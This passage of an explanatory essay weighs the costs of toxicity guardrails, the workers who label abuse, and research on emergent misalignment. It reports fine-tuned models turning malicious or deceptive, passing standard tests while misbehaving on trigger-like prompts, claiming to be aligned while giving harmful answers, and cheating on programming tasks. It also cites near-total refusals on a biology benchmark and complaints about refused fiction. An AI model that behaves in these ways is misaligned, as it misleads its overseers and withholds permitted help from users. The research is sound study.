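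Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the two outcomes are. Let *h* be the harm done by an abusive reply that reaches its reader, and *c* the harm done by blocking a harmless one. The guardrail does more good than harm if 190*h* is greater than 4,999*c*, which means that *h*/*c* must be greater than about 26. More generally, the break-even ratio is

*h*/*c* = (*F*/*R*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*,

where *b* is the share of replies that are abusive, *R* is the share of those that the guardrail catches, and *F* is the share of harmless replies that it blocks.

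The ratio rises when users have asked for some of the abuse. Blocking a requested roast prevents no harm and inconveniences the user, so it counts as a drawback rather than a benefit. This comparison assumes that a blocked roast is as bad as any other wrongly blocked reply.

| Who asked for the 200 abusive replies | Blocks that prevent harm | Blocks that do harm | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
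| Nobody | 190 | 4,999 | 26 |
| Half: users who wanted them for private fun | 95 | 5,094 | 54 |
| Nine in ten: users who wanted them for private fun | 19 | 5,170 | 272 |
| All: harassers, 60% of whom get the abuse elsewhere | 76 | 4,999 | 66 |

If every abusive reply were a private joke, the guardrail would prevent no harm and could never break even. Harassment is different because *h* is also larger. A threat that reaches a former partner may do far more than 66 times as much harm as blocking a recipe.

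The guardrail is easily worth having for the tutor. When it blocks a reply, the program can write another, so a false alarm delays the pupil by only about a second. Almost any parent would accept 26 such delays over thousands of lessons to spare a child one message calling him stupid. A novelist who gets a flat refusal in the middle of a scene loses much more. Developers can therefore improve the balance by making false alarms less annoying, even without a better classifier.

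An average of 26 harmless replies blocked for each abusive one stopped can hide a much worse ratio at the margin. Suppose the developer of the same service lowers the threshold, so that the guardrail catches 98% of abusive replies but blocks 2% of harmless ones. It now stops 6 more abusive replies and blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones, or 2,500 for each additional abusive reply stopped. Better post-training also raises the ratio. If it cuts the number of abusive replies from 200 to 20, the original guardrail blocks about 263 harmless replies for every abusive one it stops, and may no longer be worth using.

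### Work that needs abusive text

Some people need a model to handle abusive language accurately. A translator has to keep a threat as threatening as the original, and a moderator has to recognise slurs. Researchers who build abuse detectors need training examples, which is why the Qwen Team used a base model.

Google seems to have allowed for some of these uses. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces an investigation in which Varsha Bansal interviewed contractors who rate the answers of Google's AI products. One contractor, Rachael Sawyer, said that Google's model could not output racial slurs at all until February 2025, when the rule changed so that it could repeat a slur the user had written but not introduce one itself. Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed. Such a rule suits translators, and moderators who paste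 in messages to classify, but does little for novelists or researchers who need new examples.

Fiction is also hard to label. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes a worker who had to label an explicit story about Batman's sidekick, Robin, that began with rape and then became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, and the document that recorded her question contains no reply. A detector trained on such labels will learn whatever the worker guessed. The number of writers affected is unknown, and Hartford's complaint that models refuse to write villains is anecdotal.

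The best measurements come from social simulation, where researchers use models to imitate people, for example to study how an argument spreads online. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine open-weight models to reply to real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. When they had examples of the user's writing, relevant earlier posts and a choice among 20 attempts, its accuracy fell to roughly 70–80%.

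On all three platforms, the toxicity score was among the features that most often revealed that a reply came from a model. On X and Reddit, it became more important after the team optimised the replies, because other signs, such as the number of hashtags, had become less useful. The feature ranking shows that toxicity differed between people and models, but not which were ruder. The models were probably too polite, since they also differed from people in positive emotion and affection, and base models were harder to detect than models post-trained to follow instructions. Simulated arguments that are even slightly too polite could mislead researchers about how real arguments escalate.

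Post-training changes much more than politeness, so suppression may be responsible for only part of the gap. Models can also produce toxic language in simulations. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found many toxic posts on a social network of AI agents. As on human networks, most of them came from many moderately toxic accounts rather than a few extreme ones. But toxic accounts clustered together less than they do on human networks, so even a simulation that includes toxic language may get the social pattern wrong.

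Human readers are much easier to fool than a classifier. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had participants compare real Reddit conversations with ones written by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and concluded that models can write realistic discussions. The two findings are compatible, because a reader of one conversation can easily miss a slight excess of courtesy that is obvious across thousands of replies. That excess matters little for producing a believable example but a lot for estimating how often people insult each other.

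Researchers can partly avoid this loss by using base models. That works only while developers release them, which not all do.

### The people who label abuse

Classifiers learn from labels, and for years people made those labels by reading the text. The best-documented case is OpenAI's work with Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. According to Perrigo, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages in November 2021 to train a detector that it later built into ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the tool and said their work also helped remove toxic text from training data.

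About three dozen workers took part, in teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them more than 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70 and that pay could reach $3.74 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said therapists were available at any time. The company ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

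Low pay was the easiest part of this to fix. Doubling the lowest take-home wage would have added $1.32, or about 11% before tax, to an hourly price of $12.50. Better pay would not have prevented the trauma, and the suppression of toxic language cannot be blamed for all of it. One worker said that a passage describing sexual abuse kept coming back to him, and only one of the three teams dealt with hate speech. A developer that tolerated insults would still need people or software to label descriptions of child abuse.

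The same caution applies to many later cases. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography and then worked a second job posing as sex chatbots. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Siasat's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate* describes Monsumi Murmu, who reviews at least 800 violent or sexual images and videos a day in an Indian village for about 20,000 rupees a month. These jobs are at least as disturbing as labelling insults, but they mostly serve purposes other than making language models less toxic.

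American raters earn more but face some of the same problems. The workers in Bansal's investigation worked for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, and earned at least $16 an hour. Sawyer took a job as a "writing analyst" and ended up reviewing violent and sexual text full-time, with about ten minutes for each task. She described panic attacks and said her employer offered no mental health support. The way raters settled disagreements also raised doubts about the labels. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and one worker said that the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing the answer. The resulting label would not show that they had disagreed.

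#### Whether AI has taken over the work

Language models now label a lot of text. GPT-4o classified 3 million web pages for Mendu and colleagues, and the two judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit produced about 14.3 million annotations. At 200 passages a shift, one person would need more than 300 years to do the same. That figure is a poor measure of how many workers models have spared this work, because nobody would have hired people for a job of that size.

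Social media offers clearer evidence that models are replacing human moderators. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that by June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests Meta used to send to people. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the company planned to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), Meta says its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Both accounts could be true, because the systems could do better than people on average but worse in some languages.

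Employing fewer workers does not necessarily reduce the harm to each one who remains. If software handles the obvious cases, people are left with the ambiguous ones and with whatever the software flags as worst. Murmu's job already works this way, because algorithms select what she sees. GlobalLogic's team of raters shrank to about 1,500 in 2025 after a series of layoffs, but the workers did not report that the remaining text was easier to read.

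Losing the job is also a poor remedy for bad treatment at work. casilli.fr's *New Report by AFP* reports that GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, after several had complained about pay. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association, of which Asia is secretary general, wants contracts that guarantee fair pay, breaks, and psychological support for anyone exposed to harmful content. More than a hundred people attended the first meeting of a wider group, Data Workers United, held online in late November 2026. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the group plans to offer training and support for labour disputes over the next two years. Confidentiality clauses often forbid such workers to discuss their work, so the documented cases are probably a small part of the total.

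## Whether toxicity work helps against graver risks or draws effort from them

Rude chatbots are a small problem compared with some others that AI may cause. For example, a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, or a future system could escape its developers' control. Some people who worry about such disasters think work on toxic language is a poor use of effort. Few researchers know how to make AI systems safe, and any time they spend on reducing insults leaves less for preventing disasters. Companies also call both kinds of work "safety", so a firm that is mainly protecting its brand can seem cautious.

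### One word for two kinds of work

*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes part of the confusion over "AI safety" to people who fear extinction. Around 2015 they adopted the term to make their concern respectable, since it also covered problems such as self-driving car crashes. Racial and gender bias later became major targets of early safety work on language models. The author thinks this made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to dismiss the whole field as "wokeness", including its worries about unemployment and extinction. If so, toxicity work hinders work on graver risks by weakening its political support rather than by taking researchers' time.

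The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *beware safety washing* distinguishes several reasons a developer might stop a model from making sexist remarks. They may want practice for stopping a later system from killing everyone, they may simply want less sexism, or they may find the graver problem too hard and do the part they know how to do. The work draws effort from the graver problem only in the last case, and only if the developer would otherwise have attempted it.

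People whose priorities are quite different from preventing extinction also distrust the label "safety". De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, treat corporate talk of safety as a product of power and warn researchers who study how people use computers against legitimising it. They want more attention to accountability, equity and justice. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes an inclusive definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Toxicity work qualifies, but the definition doesn't help in deciding what to do first.

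The complaint about wasted effort holds only if the effort could go elsewhere. If five of a company's 50 safety researchers work on abusive language, moving all five would add 11% to the effort on other safety work, provided they were equally good at it. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the accusation that companies suppress toxicity to protect their brands. A company with that motive would suppress insults whether or not the work was called "safety", and if it stopped, it might not spend the savings on research into loss of control. The objection to calling the work "safety" is stronger, because a company can still point to its polite chatbot when asked about weapons.

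Figures on how each company divides its researchers, computing and money would settle much of this question. The history of the word "safety" doesn't show that work on insults took staff from anything else. A model's behaviour gives only a hint of how its developer divides resources. Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly every prompt in the biology benchmark described earlier, which suggests that Anthropic takes the risk from weapons very seriously but doesn't show how many people it assigns to that risk.

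### Whether safety scores only measure ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title for a more specific fault: presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. To detect it, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the direction *v* along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. The ability score of model *i* is

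*a*ᵢ = (*Bv*)ᵢ.

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. The team ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety test, then computed the correlation between the ability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

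| Safety test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

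Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests mostly tracked models' general ability. Several tests of bias and jailbreaks, the subjects closest to toxic language, had low correlations with ability, which the paper defines as below 40%. With only 26 models, though, a measured correlation of 33.2% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −6% to 64%. Older results also suggest that greater ability doesn't by itself reduce toxicity. GPT-3 was about as toxic as the far smaller GPT-2, so a developer who makes a model less toxic has probably done more than improve its general ability.

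That answers one objection to toxicity work, but it doesn't show that the work matters. A test of something trivial, such as whether a model ends every reply with a limerick, would probably have a low correlation with ability too. Ren and colleagues also advise researchers to choose problems that will persist or worsen as models improve. Knowledge useful for weapons is clearly such a problem. Unprompted abuse is a weaker candidate, because ordinary post-training already removes most of it.

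### Toxicity as a practice problem

Defenders of toxicity work can reply that insults were a good subject to learn on. Insults are common, easy to provoke and easy to recognise, so researchers could see whether a method worked before trying it on something dangerous.

The best example of toxicity work helping against graver risks is automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for another's failures. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had a language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. Developers now search for many other failures this way. In 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Their design resembles a toxicity guardrail, although Anthropic needed new training examples.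 Filtering training data has also worked better against dangerous biological knowledge than against abusive language.

Toxicity work contributed less to training on human preferences, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed in 2017 on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later used toxicity as one measure of whether the method worked on text. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful.

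Redwood Research, a non-profit, took on a harder task: training a system to continue stories without ever letting a character get hurt. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* presents the project as a direct test of whether an AI will learn the boundaries of a category as people intend them, which is an old dispute. Redwood reported in 2022 that training on deliberately difficult examples doubled the time that contractors using a special tool needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes. An error every half hour under attack might be tolerable in a system that guards against insults, but not in one that guards against biological weapons.

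Raters can also recognize an insult such as "you're too stupid for fractions" more easily than some graver dangers. A model that deceives its developers may write answers that look fine to every rater, and training on the ratings would then reward the deception. The argument that toxicity work is practice for graver risks also justifies past work better than future work. Once a method succeeds on insults, researchers learn very little from using it to halve an already tiny rate of abuse.

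### How bad advice brings out a toxic character

Toxic language might also matter if the character that produces it is dangerous in other ways. The evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a model simply losing its tendency to refuse. Their insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests didn't become broadly malicious.

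In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of this misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on each set of answers and tested them on 44 questions meant to reveal malice. The correct answers caused no misalignment, but every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money to rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

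The team then used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary of directions described earlier, to measure how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million features rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original GPT-4o with the 1,000 features that had risen most. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Adding its direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones.

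Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, including villains who give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villain character because this makes those answers more probable and so lowers the training loss, but it also brings out the villain's other habits. They cite Lee's study of toxicity in GPT-2 as evidence that a few directions can describe a broad change in behaviour.

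The word "toxic" may misdescribe the feature. Steering towards it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts, in the style of a comic-book villain, and several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature, one that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant, raised the rate to 62%, while randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The strongest feature responded to propagandistic praise in Llama 3.1 8B and to a Machiavellian strategist in Qwen2.5 7B, neither of which needs to involve rude language.

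Other work disputes how general the effect is and what causes it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across runs with different random seeds, and stopping training early avoided the problem. This may not conflict with Vetter's results, because Wang and colleagues found that insecure code did less damage than bad advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, so its answers become erratic whichever role it plays.

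### What happened when a model learned to swear

If bad language and bad conduct are traits of one character, training a model to swear should make it behave worse. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, by a researcher writing as megasilverfist, describes a test of this idea. Llama 3.1 8B first wrote short accounts of topics from Wikipedia. Another model added swearing but kept the facts, and two models screened the results for hostility to the reader, invented claims and ethnic insults. About 2,000 texts passed. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the profane texts and another on the polite originals.

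An automatic judge rated many of the profane model's answers as misaligned, partly because of their language. It gave 10 points out of 100 to a foul-mouthed but harmless account of an Arctic seed vault. The bias shrank, but didn't disappear, after the researcher changed the judge and told it to ignore profanity. The researcher then read the 75 worst-rated answers and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were merely selfish. In one of the 10, the model demanded that the user track down a woman who had left it. Most of the remaining answers were in keeping with someone who swears a lot, such as a gruff reply to a bored user that ended with an offer of help. The comparison model gave no malicious answers.

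The exact numbers mean little because they come from one small model, judged mainly by one reader. The result suggests that some malice accompanies swearing, but much less than a judge offended by swearing would report. Other tasteless material can have a similar effect. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) reports emergent misalignment in a model trained on harmless answers that kept mentioning excrement.

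It is unclear whether the foul-mouthed character and the villain are the same. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that models misaligned by different training sets converged on one direction in their activations. But when megasilverfist compared the directions from several models, including the profane one, the directions fell into at least two clusters. If megasilverfist's finding is right, suppressing coarse language may do little to suppress the more dangerous character.

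### Whether removing the words removes the character

A model's toxic character can lead to wider misbehaviour even if its toxic language isn't the cause. To protect against graver risks, suppression would have to weaken that character as well as change how the model talks.

Existing safety training protects unevenly against misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward models for their own bad answers, the versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. Changes to pretraining data didn't help. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on each of three harmful datasets, and all became misaligned, including the one trained on filtered text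 and the one trained on extra stories about well-behaved AI.

Later training to repair a misaligned model can be superficial. Wang and colleagues reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% with 35 steps of training on secure code, and even training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that some models pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. After they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless conversation, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt also asked for the answer in the form of Python code. Training on 10,000 civil examples after the insecure code left the same kind of weakness.

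In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes. The model behaved well towards a user bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from a user bored on a fishing trip. A test that uses only ordinary conversation would miss this. Asking the model to describe itself may not reveal the problem either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, and some of the models produced harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned.

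The most direct comparison between abuse and other misconduct comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with about 400 test items for each. If a behaviour occurs at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

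A rise from 50% to 70% is a shift of 0.4, because it covers 20 of the 50 percentage points left below 100%. The table shows average shifts for five of the models.

| Model | Abusive content | Deception | Average of all eight behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.644 | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.311 | 0.446 | 0.306 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.173 | 0.587 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.046 | 0.425 | 0.079 |
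| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Gemma 4 became much more deceptive but hardly more abusive, so a developer who watched only for abuse would have thought the fine-tuning nearly harmless. The formula exaggerates this contrast because the models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases. A shift of 0.425 therefore means that deception rose by roughly 13 to 23 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for abuse. Qwen may have been unaffected only because of its design, since the fine-tuning method left much of the model unchanged.

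Toxicity filters would also miss most of the training data that causes misalignment, because bad advice is usually polite. Even a broader filter catches only part of it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each example of bad career advice contributed to misalignment. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%. Removing the 20% rated most harmful by the classifier WildGuard made no significant difference.

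In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI read a dataset and predict which failures training on it would cause. Given one case where a failure increased and one where it didn't, their best method ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time. Removing the flagged examples usually improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions but had no clear benefit in open conversation.

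### Whether suppression could hide a useful warning

Abusive output can help a developer find a deeper fault. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI discovered a bad change in the bot's instructions. If a guardrail had deleted every antisemitic post, the faulty instructions might have stayed in place much longer and affected the bot in subtler ways.

Domingues and colleagues provide some evidence that abuse is a useful sign of general misalignment. A model's misalignment rate on eight standard questions accounted for 76% of the variation in how much more abusive it had become, but only 28% of the variation in deception. A sudden rise in abuse is therefore a good reason to examine a model closely, though a lack of abuse is much weaker evidence that it is aligned, as Gemma 4 shows.

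Developers can keep this warning without exposing users to abuse, because a guardrail can record the replies it blocks. If the number of abusive replies it blocks rises from 200 to 2,000 per million after an update, either the model or its users have changed, and the developer can find out which.

A model's activations can give an earlier warning. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

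Whether this signal survives suppression probably depends on the method. A guardrail doesn't change the model's activations, and preference training seems to leave most of the mechanisms that produce abuse in place. The erasure method of Sepahvand and colleagues is riskier because it blurs the difference between toxic and civil activations, which could also make a toxic persona harder to detect. Researchers could test this by applying the method to a model, fine-tuning the model on data containing 5% bad advice, and checking whether the toxic persona feature's activation still rises before the model starts to misbehave.
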